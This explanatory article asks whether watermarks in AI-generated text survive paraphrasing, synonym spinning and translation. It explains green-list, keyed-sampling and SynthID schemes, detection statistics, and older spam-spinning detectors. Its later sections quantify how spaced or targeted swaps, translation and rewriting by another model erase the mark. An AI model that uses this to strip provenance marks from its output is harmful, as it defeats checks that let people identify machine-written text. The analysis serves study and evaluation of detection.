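# Do watermarks on AI-written text survive paraphrasing and synonym spinning?

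## What a text watermark is and what counts as surviving a rewrite

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the word choices of machine-written text. A secret key sets the pattern, and anyone who holds the key can test for it. Readers cannot see it, and it adds no hidden characters. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's models as the large systems that now use one. With OpenAI's models, developers can opt in, and the coding tool Codex is getting the watermark in the European Union. Companies use watermarks in large part because of the EU's AI Act, which has required providers to make generated text detectable by machine since August 2, 2026, with a grace period for older systems that ended on December 2 (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026, *Watermarking*).

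A text watermark consists of word choices, so anyone can weaken it by changing the words. Software has long been able to swap synonyms, and language models can now rewrite whole pages in seconds. How much of the watermark survives depends on how it works, how heavy the rewrite is and how long the text is.

### How a key settles the choice of words

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, 100 tokens are roughly 75 English words, so a 150-word paragraph is about 200 tokens. For each new token, the model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, a fixed list of 50,000 tokens or more. The software running the model then picks one entry at random, weighted by these probabilities.

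Often one token is almost certain to be drawn. Raschka's *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works* gives the example "The capital of Germany is", after which "Berlin" holds nearly all the probability. After "The weather today is cold and", the words "gray" and "overcast" are about equally likely, so the draw is close to a coin flip. Entropy measures this freedom, from low when only one token is right to high when many would do.

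An ordinary system takes the random number for each draw from an arbitrary generator. A watermarking system computes it from the secret key and the few tokens just written. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Google's SynthID-Text, used the last four tokens. The same key and tokens always produce the same number, so a key holder can recompute it later. Because the preceding tokens keep changing, the key favors "gray" in one sentence and "overcast" in the next, and neither word reveals the watermark on its own. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The game plays as usual, but someone who has both the list of moves and the digits can tell where the moves came from.

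Other designs, such as the 2023 green-list watermark, keep the random draw but use the key to select tokens and raise their probability. In both cases the watermark lies in many small choices that don't matter to the reader. Raschka's example is a four-line passage about a cold day with seven interchangeable pairs ("light" or "gentle" breeze, "cup" or "mug" of tea). These pairs give 128 versions, all in good English, and the key determines which one appears.

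### Detection as a statistical test

A detector needs the key and the text, but not the language model. It repeats the computation at every position and counts how often the words agree with the key.

Suppose a watermark's key is a secret list of heads and tails. A fair coin will match the list on about half its flips, while a slightly rigged coin matches it on 70 percent. After 20 flips, the rigged coin will have about 14 matches, which is weak evidence of rigging because a fair coin does at least that well in about 6 percent of trials. After 200 flips, it will have about 140 matches, and a fair coin does at least that well less than once in 100 million trials. The evidence is stronger even though the rigging is the same, because the surplus of matches grows in proportion to the number of flips (from 4 to 40), while the variation due to chance grows only with the square root (from about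 2 to about 7). Longer text gives stronger evidence of a watermark for the same reason.

A text's score is its number of matches, suitably scaled, and a detector flags every text whose score exceeds a chosen threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of unmarked texts it flags, and the detection rate is the share of marked texts it flags. A higher threshold lowers both, so a detection rate means little without its false-positive rate. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) sets the threshold at four standard deviations above the chance average. For 200 tokens, that is about 128 matches, compared with the 100 expected by chance. In theory, this threshold flags 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. The paper's detector flagged 98.4 percent of marked 200-token texts from a small model when the texts had not been rewritten.

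A watermark is harder to detect in low-entropy text, where the next word is predictable. Anthropic's example is a sentence that begins "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". The next word has to be "Mathematica", so the key can't affect the choice. A forced word still agrees with the secret list half the time, as it would in a human's sentence, so it adds length but no evidence. If 100 of the 200 flips above were forced, the expected count would fall from 140 to 120, under the threshold of 128, and the detector would miss the text more often than not. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) gives a request to recite a Wordsworth poem as another case where a watermark won't work.

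Actual missed detections follow this pattern. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues excluded the lowest-entropy quarter of their texts, the detector caught all of the remaining 375. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger models tend to have lower entropy when choosing the next word, and that training on human feedback can lower it further. A detection rate measured on a small 2023 model may therefore overstate how detectable the same watermark is in a large model today.

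### Watermarks, post-hoc detectors and file metadata

The term "AI detector" often refers to post-hoc detectors, such as Pangram or GPTZero, which have little in common with watermark detectors. They have no key and rely on style or probability to assess whether a text reads like a machine's. Anthropic gives overuse of the word "quietly" as an example of the habits they pick up. Their advantage is that they can be run on text from any model, whether or not the provider cooperated. But their false-positive rates come from past test sets rather than from theory, and Dathathri and colleagues warn of poor results on unfamiliar kinds of text and more false alarms for some groups, including non-native speakers.

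A watermark detector checks only for a particular provider's mark. Anthropic's key can show that Claude probably contributed to a text, but not whether Claude wrote it or heavily edited someone else's, and it can't identify text from Gemini. A negative result is even less informative. It doesn't show that a human wrote the text because, as Delbianco and colleagues point out, texts without a given provider's mark include human writing, the output of every other model, and marked text that has lost its mark to rewriting.

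Signed metadata is a note attached to a file, with a cryptographic signature, recording which software made or processed the file. The signature makes the note hard to forge, but someone who copies a paragraph into an email leaves the note behind, because it is attached to the file and not to the words. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots as other ways to lose it. A watermark stays in the copied words. For this reason, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which usually combines several layers of marking, accepts a watermark alone for free-form text. Signatories must apply one to texts longer than 200 tokens.

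### Spinning, paraphrasing and translation

Rewriting comes in several kinds, and they do very different amounts of damage. Take this passage of 26 words:

> The council closed the old bridge on Monday because inspectors found cracks in two supports. Drivers must use the northern road until repairs finish in March.

Spinning is the automatic replacement of words or short phrases by listed synonyms, with the sentence structure left mostly alone:

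> The council shut the aged bridge on Monday because inspectors discovered cracks in two supports. Motorists must use the northern route until repairs end in March.

Paraphrasing is the rewriting of whole sentences or passages by a language model, so that wording and structure change and the meaning stays:

The council shut the old bridge on Monday after an inspection found two cracked supports. Motorists have to take the northern route until March, when repairs should end.

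Translation moves the meaning into another language, here French:

Le conseil municipal a fermé le vieux pont lundi, car des inspecteurs ont découvert des fissures dans deux piliers. Les automobilistes doivent emprunter la route du nord jusqu'à la fin des réparations, en mars.

To measure how much a rewrite changes word order, one can count how many pairs of surviving words are still in their original order.

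| Version | Words kept, of 26 | Pairs of kept words still in order | Runs of five words left intact, of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spun | 20 | 190 of 190 | 1 |
| Paraphrased | 13 | 42 of 78 | 1 |
| French | 0 | no pairs left | 0 |

A watermark that ties each choice to the four preceding tokens needs runs of five unchanged tokens (treating each word here as one token). As the last column shows, six well-spread synonyms break all but one of those runs, as many as the paraphrase breaks, even though the spun version looks far closer to the original. The number of surviving words is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence of the watermark survives. In a longer text, the reliance on unbroken runs can help the detector, because rewriters tend to leave some stock phrases whole.

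Translating a text into French removes any watermark that lay in its English words. Translating it back restores the mark only where the second translator happens to choose the original wording. But if Claude does the translating or paraphrasing, it chooses the new words, and the result carries a fresh watermark. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, note that a test of removal therefore needs a rewriting model other than the watermarked one.

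### The meaning of "survive"

From here on, a watermark's survival means its detection rate on rewritten text of a stated length, at a stated false-positive rate, where the rewrite keeps the meaning. These conditions matter because the detection rate varies greatly with each of them.

Differences in how studies handle the false-positive rate cause the most confusion about whether a watermark survives. Many papers instead report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones too low for any school or newspaper to use. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) reports an AUC above 0.85 at 200 tokens after language models paraphrased green-list text. Krishna and colleagues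 tested the same type of watermark on 300-token texts at a fixed false-positive rate of 1 percent, and detection fell from 100 percent to 57.2 percent under their heaviest paraphrasing. The first result looks like survival and the second like failure, but they don't contradict each other. The teams used different models and rewrites, and much of the apparent disagreement comes from their different measures. The false-positive rate made an even larger difference when Krishna and colleagues ran DetectGPT, a post-hoc detector, on unparaphrased text from GPT-3.5. It detected 26.5 percent of the texts at a false-positive rate of 20 percent, and none at 1 percent.

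Length matters because paraphrasing weakens the evidence more often than it destroys it. In the reliability experiments, the AUC rose above 0.9 when the original texts had 600 tokens. Human volunteers who tried to remove the watermark did so more effectively than the machine paraphrasers, but the detector still caught their rewrites after about 800 tokens on average, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Detection depends on the length of the text after rewriting. GPT-3.5 tended to summarize when told to paraphrase, cutting 600-token texts to about 300, so some of the evidence was lost because the texts were shorter.

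A claim that a watermark survives paraphrasing should also say how heavy the rewrite was. At the lightest setting of Krishna and colleagues' paraphrasing model, detection fell only to 97.1 percent. A report could honestly cite that figure to say the watermark survives, or the 57.2 percent figure to say it doesn't. The claim should also give the text's entropy, or at least describe the kind of text. Delbianco and colleagues simulated a small watermark on texts of 1,600 tokens with 15 percent of the tokens replaced. Their detector returned "inconclusive" for about 5 percent of the texts where the simulated model had more freedom, and for about 52 percent where it had less.

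A rewrite must preserve the text's meaning to count, because anyone can remove a watermark by deleting the text and writing about something else. Krishna and colleagues checked this with P-SP, which automatically scores similarity in meaning. They required a score above 0.76, the average for pairs of human translations of the same novel; random paragraphs from the same book scored 0.09. The reliability study took 0.7 as its mark of an expert paraphrase. Delbianco and colleagues caution that scores of this kind can miss a negation or a changed name, so a version of the passage above that closed the northern road and kept the bridge open might pass.

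Providers' own statements mostly omit these details. According to Google's *SynthID* page for developers, the text watermark is robust to cropping, a few changed words and mild paraphrasing, but detection confidence is much lower after a thorough rewrite or a translation. Anthropic expects some of Claude's mark to remain after light editing and none after a complete rewrite. Both statements are probably true, but they can't be compared with the 57.2 percent figure or with each other, because neither includes a text length or a false-positive rate and readers can't tell how much change counts as "mild" or "light". The Code of Practice calls on signatories, including Anthropic, to test their marks against synonym substitution, paraphrasing and translation cycles, so the missing figures should exist now or soon, though the providers may not publish them.

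## Spun articles and the web-spam detectors that caught them

Software that rewrites text automatically was on sale more than a decade before anyone watermarked a large language model. Its main customers were web spammers, who wanted to publish the same content on hundreds of pages without search engines recognizing them as copies. In response, researchers built detectors that needed no watermark key or help from whoever produced the text, and some worked very well.

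### Why spammers spun articles

Search engines rank a page partly by the links that point to it, so a spammer who wants a shop to rank higher can post articles on hundreds of other sites, each linking to the shop. Copying an existing article is the cheapest way to get one, but search engines often penalize duplicate content. Spammers therefore rephrase what they copy, as *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (Farooq, 2019) explains. *DSpin* (Zhang, Wang and Voelker, 2014) reports that people on job sites rewrote articles by hand for $2 to $8 an hour, while one seller offered to spin an article automatically and post 500 versions for $5.

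The most popular program at the time, The Best Spinner, cost $77 a year. It relied on a synonym dictionary, which in August 2013 had 750,114 synonyms in 92,386 entries. The program turned an article into a template, with braces around each set of alternatives and vertical bars between them. A template for the first sentence of the bridge passage in the previous section could look like this:

> The council {closed|shut|sealed} the {old|aged} bridge on Monday because inspectors {found|discovered|noticed|spotted} cracks in two {supports|pillars}.

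The program makes a version by picking one alternative from each set, so the number of versions is the product of the set sizes, here 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 48. If the second sentence of the passage has sets of two, two and three, the total rises to 576. An article with 100 sets of three has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ versions, but two versions picked at random still use the same alternative in about a third of the sets. The Best Spinner could also submit its output to Copyscape, a commercial plagiarism checker, so spammers knew before posting whether a version would pass.

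### Shingles, Jaccard similarity and MinHash

To find near-copies, a search engine needs a measure that tolerates small differences, such as a new date or menu. Andrei Broder and colleagues published the classic one in 1997. A program cuts each page into shingles, which are overlapping runs of *k* consecutive words. With *k* = 5, the 15-word bridge sentence has 11 shingles, starting with "The council closed the old" and "council closed the old bridge" and ending with "found cracks in two supports".

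The program then computes the Jaccard similarity of two pages, which is the number of shingles they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical pages score 1, and pages with no shingle in common score 0. Now take a version from the template that swaps three of the 15 words, or one in five:

> The council shut the old bridge on Monday because inspectors discovered cracks in two pillars.

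Only three of the 11 shingles survive: "the old bridge on Monday", "old bridge on Monday because" and "bridge on Monday because inspectors". The similarity is 3 / (11 + 11 − 3), or about 0.16, even though 12 of the 15 words are the same.

Long articles behave in much the same way. If a spinner swaps each word with a probability of one in five, a five-word shingle survives only if none of its five words is swapped, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The spun article's similarity to the original is then about 0.20. If the swaps fall on exactly every fifth word, no shingle survives. Two spun versions resemble each other even less than they resemble the original, because each has its own swaps. Their similarity is about 0.06, ignoring cases where both happen to get the same synonym. Search engines often have to make this harder comparison because spammers post many versions of an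 article.

Storing and comparing every shingle of every page would take too much space and time, so search engines compress the sets, for example with MinHash. A hash function converts each shingle into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same shingle, and the program keeps only the smallest number from each page. Every shingle in the two pages combined is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two pages' minimums match only if that shingle is in both. The chance of a match therefore equals the Jaccard similarity. With 200 different hash functions, a page of any length becomes a list of 200 numbers, and the share of matching numbers estimates the similarity to within a few percentage points. For the two bridge sentences, about 32 of the 200 would match.

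MinHash reduces the computation needed for the comparison but doesn't make it any better at matching text whose words have been replaced with synonyms. Shorter shingles would help because more of them survive spinning, but unrelated pages also share many short runs of words. The makers of The Best Spinner knew this, and their manual advised changing at least one word in four to avoid detection, because checkers such as Copyscape produce too many false positives with shingles of three words or fewer.

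Zhang and colleagues tested this on a 482-word article about mobile advertising. When they set The Best Spinner to replace one word in three, the spun versions still shared 79 percent of their words with the original, but their average similarity in four-word shingles was 47.5 percent. When the program tried to replace every word, the average shingle similarity was 23.2 percent, barely above the 20.1 percent for unrelated articles.

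That last figure can't be right as it stands, because unrelated articles don't share a fifth of their four-word runs. The averages probably include each article's comparison with itself. With five articles per group, these self-comparisons make up 5 of the 25 and add 20 percentage points to the average. Without them, the similarity would be about 4 percent for the most heavily spun articles and about 0.1 percent for unrelated ones. Shingles may therefore have provided more evidence than the paper concluded, though far too little for a near-copy detector.

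### Comparing the words a spinner can't change

Zhang and colleagues built their detector, DSpin, on the dictionary they extracted from the spinning program The Best Spinner. DSpin classes words with a dictionary entry as mutable and all others as immutable, because The Best Spinner has nothing to replace them with. It then computes the Jaccard similarity of two articles from their immutable words alone, which on average made up only 6 percent of the text.

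On the same test article, the similarity was 92.4 percent when the spinner replaced one word in three. It never fell below 74.9 percent in any setting, compared with 27.8 percent for unrelated articles. If self-comparisons inflated these averages too, the true figures are all somewhat lower, but the gap remains wide. DSpin passes pairs that score at least 75 percent to a slower check of their mutable words. This check counts two words as a match if they are identical, synonyms, or synonyms of synonyms, and rejects pairs with less than 70 percent overlap.

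In a larger test, the researchers spun 30 articles 20 times each, and DSpin matched all 600 versions to their sources. The spinner and the detector used the same dictionary, which made the test easier than real detection. But the dictionary changed slowly, with 94 percent of its words the same after 138 days.

The team then ran DSpin on pages collected in December 2012 from 797 wikis that spammers had targeted. After removing pages that were too short, mostly links or not in English, they had 632,966 left. Of these, 225,070 were spun and 205,085 were exact duplicates, which means many spammers hadn't spun their text at all. On GoArticles, a large article directory, DSpin found 71,876 spun pages among about a million. Four out of five groups of spun wiki pages had nine pages or fewer, but one campaign placed 716 pages on 228 sites. Nearly three-quarters of the wiki campaigns lasted less than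 a day. In groups that contained both wiki pages and a GoArticles page, the wiki pages usually appeared weeks or months later, which suggests that spammers were taking articles from the directory to spin.

To check for false positives, the researchers read two pages from each of 198 groups and found no unrelated pairs. With a sample of that size, up to 1.5 percent of matches could still be wrong. The researchers could not count the spun pages that DSpin missed, so its detection rate on the real web is unknown.

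Zhang and colleagues expected spammers to respond by changing the dictionary more often or by keeping it on a remote server. To counter this, they proposed running sample texts through the spinner and recording which words never changed. That would work for any tool with a stable list of synonyms, even if the list is secret.

### Judging a single page

DSpin needs at least two texts from the same source, but other detectors judge a page by itself. For *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (2006), Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues hand-labeled 17,168 English pages from a Microsoft search crawl and found that 2,364 were spam. They measured features of each page such as its length, its share of common words, how well it compressed (repetitive text compresses well) and how likely its word sequences were in ordinary English. The best single feature, compressibility, identified 27.9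 percent of the spam. A combination of decision trees using all the features identified 86.2 percent and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 legitimate pages, or 1.3 percent.

Many of these features suited the spam of 2004, when pages often consisted of repeated popular search terms. Most of them would miss a spun article, because it takes its length and its mix of common words from a real article. Only the likelihood of its word sequences might reveal the spinning, since a careless synonym often produces a combination that nobody writes.

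Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, trained classifiers on 200,767 paragraphs from Wikipedia, about half of them rewritten by SpinBot, a free online spinner. The best classifier overall was based on Longformer, a language model designed for long documents. It correctly classified 99.9 percent of new Wikipedia paragraphs when the spinner was SpinBot. The researchers then tested it on text from another spinner, SpinnerChief, which was not used in training. They also gave copied and spun Wikipedia passages to Turnitin and PlagScan, two plagiarism checkers that look for matching text.

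| Wikipedia text | Match reported by Turnitin | Match reported by PlagScan | Longformer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied without changes | 98.7% | 65.0% | n/a |
| SpinnerChief, trying one word in four | 74.5% | 19.1% | 63.0% |
| SpinnerChief, trying one word in two | 50.1% | 3.1% | 67.1% |
| SpinBot | 30.2% | 0.5% | 99.9% |

Longformer had mostly learned patterns specific to SpinBot, so its accuracy fell from 99.9 percent on SpinBot text to 67.1 percent on SpinnerChief text. The amount of rewriting doesn't explain the drop, because SpinBot and the heavier SpinnerChief setting replaced a similar share of words. BERT, an older language model, did even worse, falling from 99.9 percent on SpinBot to 43 percent on the lighter SpinnerChief setting, where guessing would give about 50 percent. Human readers were less accurate than the classifiers on SpinBot, but their accuracy fell less when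 the tool changed, from an average of 78.4 percent to 65.6 percent.

The two SpinnerChief rows also show a trade-off. Swapping more words helps hide the source from a plagiarism checker but leaves more odd word choices for a classifier to find. Even so, an accuracy of 67 percent means about one judgment in three is wrong, which is too many to justify accusing a student.

### Tortured phrases in scientific papers

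Some spun text is easy to spot because it garbles technical terms. *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) collected examples from published computer science papers, including "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence, "profound neural organization" for deep neural network, "arbitrary timberland" for random forest and "flag to clamor" for signal to noise. The researchers suspected spinning software, and when they entered the correct terms into SpinBot, it produced the same kinds of phrases. A program that swaps words one at a time replaces "random" and "forest" separately, even though the term they form together has no synonym.

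The researchers searched a database of papers for 30 such phrases. Elsevier's *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the most hits, and they estimated that it had accepted around 500 questionable articles. This estimate consists mainly of 389 articles that the journal had accepted within 30 days of submission, plus some still awaiting publication, so it is not a count of proven fakes. The journal's median time to acceptance had dropped from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021.

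They also ran the 389 abstracts through a post-hoc detector made for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It gave 81 percent of them a score above 0.9, compared with 3 percent of 139,236 abstracts from Elsevier journals generally. But honest text could also score high after machine translation. None of 50 abstracts from respected mathematics journals scored above 0.9 originally, but 20 percent did after the researchers translated them into Chinese and back. One garbled introduction, which contained "dark coherent regulators", scored only 1.5 percent. A tortured phrase is better evidence than such a score because an editor can see what went wrong.

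Cabanac turned the idea into a public tool, the Problematic Paper Screener. It checks about 130 million articles against a list of more than 7,000 expressions, according to *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector* by Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues. In *Problematic Paper Screener*, a January 2025 article for The Conversation, Cabanac says the tool contributed to more than 1,000 retractions.

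A person still has to check the matches. One entry in the screener's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature* retrieves 19,626 papers that contain both "malignant growth" and "cancer", and many of those papers presumably use "malignant growth" as an ordinary English phrase. Automatic searches for new tortured phrases have the same problem. The best method in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024) found 87 percent of the tortured phrases, but 39 percent of the phrases it flagged were legitimate.

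### Google's policy on spun text

Google's current spam policy covers synonym swapping under two headings. "Scraping" includes copying content from other sites and modifying it only slightly, for example "by substituting synonyms". "Scaled content abuse" includes generating many pages from scraped material through "automated transformations like synonymizing, translating, or other obfuscation techniques" when those pages offer users little value. Sites that break these rules may rank lower or disappear from search results.

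Google's earlier rule covered automatically generated content. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced a broader rule that applies to mass-produced content "no matter how it's created". Google can therefore act on a page's purpose and its usefulness to readers, without establishing whether a person, a spinner or a language model wrote it. This approach doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a student or a machine wrote an essay.

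### What still works when a language model does the rewriting

DSpin worked because the spinner could change only the words in its dictionary. A language model can replace almost any word or rebuild the whole sentence, but its paraphrase still has to keep the facts. In the paraphrase of the bridge passage, "council", "bridge", "Monday", "northern" and "March" all survived. Names, numbers and dates can still link a rewrite to its source if someone has both texts. This evidence is weaker than DSpin's, though, because two reporters who covered the bridge closure independently would use the same names and dates. Zhang and colleagues compared spun articles with articles on unrelated topics, so their results don't show how often a detector would wrongly match two honest texts about the same event. Some later watermarks also rely on paraphrases keeping the original meaning, and place the mark in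 the meaning of a sentence instead of its words.

Traces that a classifier has to learn hold up less well. A language model chooses each word based on the words around it, so it usually keeps terms like "random forest" intact, and tortured phrases mostly disappear. Its output has other patterns that a classifier can learn, but the SpinnerChief results suggest that a classifier trained on one tool may not work well on another. The Best Spinner's dictionary hardly changed in four months, whereas AI companies now release new models every few weeks or months, and users can ask any of them for a different style. A classifier's accuracy on last year's models is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on this year's. Cabanac's screener now also looks for chatbot phrases left in papers by mistake, but this check misses papers whose authors deleted them.

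A large collection of texts is still useful for detecting rewritten articles when it contains the original. Fetterly, Manasse and Najork (2005), in *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web*, developed their method after finding German spam pages assembled from grammatical sentences. Because each sentence looked normal on its own, they searched for phrases repeated across collections of pages, one of which had 151 million. A search engine can likewise hold the article that a spammer asks a language model to rewrite, but matching the two would need a method that tolerates rewording better than matching exact phrases does.

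If the model writes a new text on request, however, there is no original on the web to find. Only the provider has a copy, so Krishna and colleagues proposed searching the provider's store of past outputs. Watermark detection doesn't require a copy, but a token watermark that depends on the four preceding tokens breaks as easily as a five-word shingle.

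## How many word swaps a token watermark tolerates

In a 200-token text, a typical token watermark stays detectable until a spinner replaces between 13 and 51 percent of the tokens. The limit depends mostly on how many preceding tokens the watermark combines with its key. Earlier text watermarks lacked this tolerance because they consisted entirely of synonym choices.

### Watermarks made of synonyms

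In the 2000s, researchers hid marks in finished documents so that, for instance, a publisher's web crawler could detect unlicensed copies. *Adversarial Watermarking Transformer* (2020) describes one method, which sorted synonyms from WordNet, a public dictionary of word meanings, into two groups that stood for 0 and 1. In the bridge passage, a key might assign 0 to "closed", "old", "discovered" and "pillars", and 1 to "shut", "aged", "found" and "supports". The software would encode 1010 as "shut the old bridge on Monday because inspectors found cracks in two pillars".

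Another round of synonym choices erases the message. A spinner that picks at random from each pair gets each bit right half the time, and so does a text that never had a mark. It doesn't need the key, and it doesn't need to know which words carry the message. Every word that carries a bit has a synonym in the dictionary, so a spinner with a similar dictionary can reach them all. (Swapping every word for its partner would actually work less well. All the bits would be wrong, and a text that disagrees with the key 40 times out of 40 is as suspicious as one that agrees 40 times.)

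Topkara, Topkara and Atallah (2006), in *The Hiding Virtues of Ambiguity*, called this attack the Achilles' heel of earlier schemes and tried to make it more damaging to the text. Their software gave priority to ambiguous replacements. For the verb "impact", it chose "touch", which has 15 senses in WordNet, over "affect", which has five. A program that later replaced the ambiguous word would often pick a synonym of the wrong sense. WordNet lists both "survive" and "die" as synonyms of "go", for example, but only "survived" is a fair substitute for "went" in "he went without water and food for 3 days". The software also kept changing words after it had embedded the message, until the text was almost as distorted as its owner would accept and any further swaps would push it over the limit.

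The ambiguity defense relied on computers being bad at telling one sense of a word from another, which language models now do well. The distortion defense damages the owner's text before anyone attacks it. These marks also carried little information, usually one or two bits per sentence according to *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025).

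### Aaronson's keyed sampling

A language model can embed a watermark in almost any word it writes, including words that aren't in any synonym dictionary. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working with OpenAI, announced a method for this in November 2022.

Aaronson's method replaces the random draw. For each candidate token, the software computes a number *r* between 0 and 1 from the key, the preceding tokens and the candidate itself. It then writes the candidate with the largest value of

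r^(1/p)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave the candidate. Suppose the model gives "gray" a probability of 0.8 and "overcast" 0.2, and the key yields 0.62 for "gray" and 0.81 for "overcast". "Gray" gets 0.62^1.25, or about 0.55, and "overcast" gets 0.81^5, or about 0.35. The software writes "gray", because an unlikely word needs a very high number to win. Averaged over all possible keys, each token wins exactly as often as its probability says it should.

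The detector recomputes *r* for each token in a text and adds up the values of −ln(1 − r). A token chosen without the key contributes 1 on average, and so does a token the model was certain to choose. A marked choice between two equally likely words contributes 1.5 on average, and a choice among four contributes about 2.1. Two hundred marked two-word choices would therefore total about 300, while unmarked text of that length averages 200 with a standard deviation of about 14.

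Fernandez and colleagues had language models rephrase existing texts with several watermarks, all using the two preceding tokens. With ordinary random sampling, Aaronson's method gave the best combination of text quality and detectability, ahead of several newer designs. It does less well when the operator lowers the "temperature", which makes the model choose its most likely words more often. In *Mark My Words*, Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) found that at low temperatures the green list needed far less text for detection than the other methods, because it is applied before the temperature setting.

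### The green list and its test

The green-list software of Kirchenbauer and colleagues takes four steps for each token:

1. It combines the key with the last *h* tokens to seed a random number generator. The number *h* is the context width, and their experiments used *h* = 1.
2. It uses the generator to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a share γ (gamma) of all tokens, often a quarter or a half.
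3. It adds a constant δ (delta) to the model's raw score for every green token and converts the scores to probabilities.
4. It draws the next token from those probabilities.

With δ = 2, every green token becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to the red ones. If green tokens held 25 percent of the probability before, they now hold 71 percent. But if a single red token held 99 percent, it still holds 93 percent, so the model will still nearly always write that token. A stricter version banned red tokens altogether, which could stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

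The detector rebuilds the green list at each position, counts the green tokens and computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here *T* is the number of tokens, *g* is the number of green tokens, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. Text written without the key has about γT green tokens. The numerator is the surplus over that number, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green count in such text, so *z* is the surplus measured in standard deviations.

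With γ = 0.25, an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens has 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the text has 100 green tokens, *z* is 50 / 6.1, or about 8.2. Chance alone would produce a count that high less than once in a trillion texts. With the threshold at 4, as in the earlier example, the detector flags any text of this length that has at least 75 green tokens.

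### What random swaps do to the score

Replacing one token can remove the watermark from several positions, much as replacing one word changes several shingles. The new token is green only by chance. The next *h* tokens stay the same, but the detector builds different green lists for them, so they too are green only by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call this knock-on effect "attack amplification".

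Now suppose the spinner replaces a share *e* of the tokens, each independently of the others. As with a shingle of h + 1 words, a token and its whole context survive with probability (1 − e)^(h+1). The surplus of green tokens shrinks by that factor, and because the length stays the same, so does the score:

z after swapping ≈ z before × (1 − e)^(h+1)

At e = 0.25, the minimum that The Best Spinner's manual advised, 75 percent of the surplus survives when h = 0, where one green list applies everywhere. That leaves about 87 green tokens and a *z* of 6.1. With h = 1, 56 percent survives and *z* is 4.6. With h = 4, only 24 percent survives, which leaves about 62 green tokens and a *z* of 1.9, well under the threshold even though three-quarters of the model's words are unchanged.

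| Context width h | z with 10% swapped | z with 25% swapped | z with 50% swapped | Share swapped when z reaches 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.3 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 51% |
| 1 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 30% |
| 2 | 6.0 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 21% |
| 4 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 13% |

At the limits in the last column, the average score equals the threshold, so the detector would miss about half of the texts. These limits are for 200-token texts. An 800-token text with the same proportion of green tokens starts with a *z* of 16.3, and its limit at h = 4 is about 24 percent rather than 13 percent. With a quarter of the tokens swapped and h = 4, a text needs about 850 tokens to reach a *z* of 4.

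The same factor applies to Aaronson's method. Swapping a token or changing its context produces a new value of *r*, and the token's average contribution falls back to 1. Google's SynthID-Text, which also uses four preceding tokens, has the same weakness.

### How real spinning differs

The formula assumes that swaps fall at random, that they hit easy and hard positions alike, and that a new word is green no more often than by chance. The first two assumptions often fail, but the third is safe as long as the spinner doesn't have the key.

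Spacing can matter more than the number of swaps, as it does for shingles. If a spinner replaces exactly every fourth token, a watermark with h = 4 loses its entire surplus, compared with 76 percent when the same share is replaced at random. If someone rewrites one continuous quarter of a document, about three-quarters of the surplus survives at any of these context widths. *Watermarking Text Generated by Black-Box Language Models* (2023) tested a mark that depends on each word and the one before it (h = 1). Detection got worse as the share of synonyms rose, which the paper explains by noting that changing half of the words rewrites every pair. That holds if the spinner changes every other word, but a quarter of the pairs survive if it changes half of the words at random.

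Spinners also tend to replace the words that hold most of the evidence. A word with good synonyms is usually one where the model had a real choice, and those are the positions where the key had an effect. Suppose that in the 200-token example, 100 tokens were forced and 25 of them are green by chance, while the other 100 were free and 75 of them are green. If all 50 swaps fall on free tokens, half of the surplus disappears even with h = 0, and *z* drops to 4.1 rather than 6.1. For ordinary prose, the table therefore probably overstates how well the watermark survives a spinner that uses a synonym dictionary.

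A third difference is that spinners replace words, while watermark detectors count tokens. Replacing a long word can change two or three tokens, and a change in spacing or punctuation can alter how the tokenizer splits the next word. Swapping 25 percent of the words may therefore change somewhat more than 25 percent of the tokens.

### The price of a small context width

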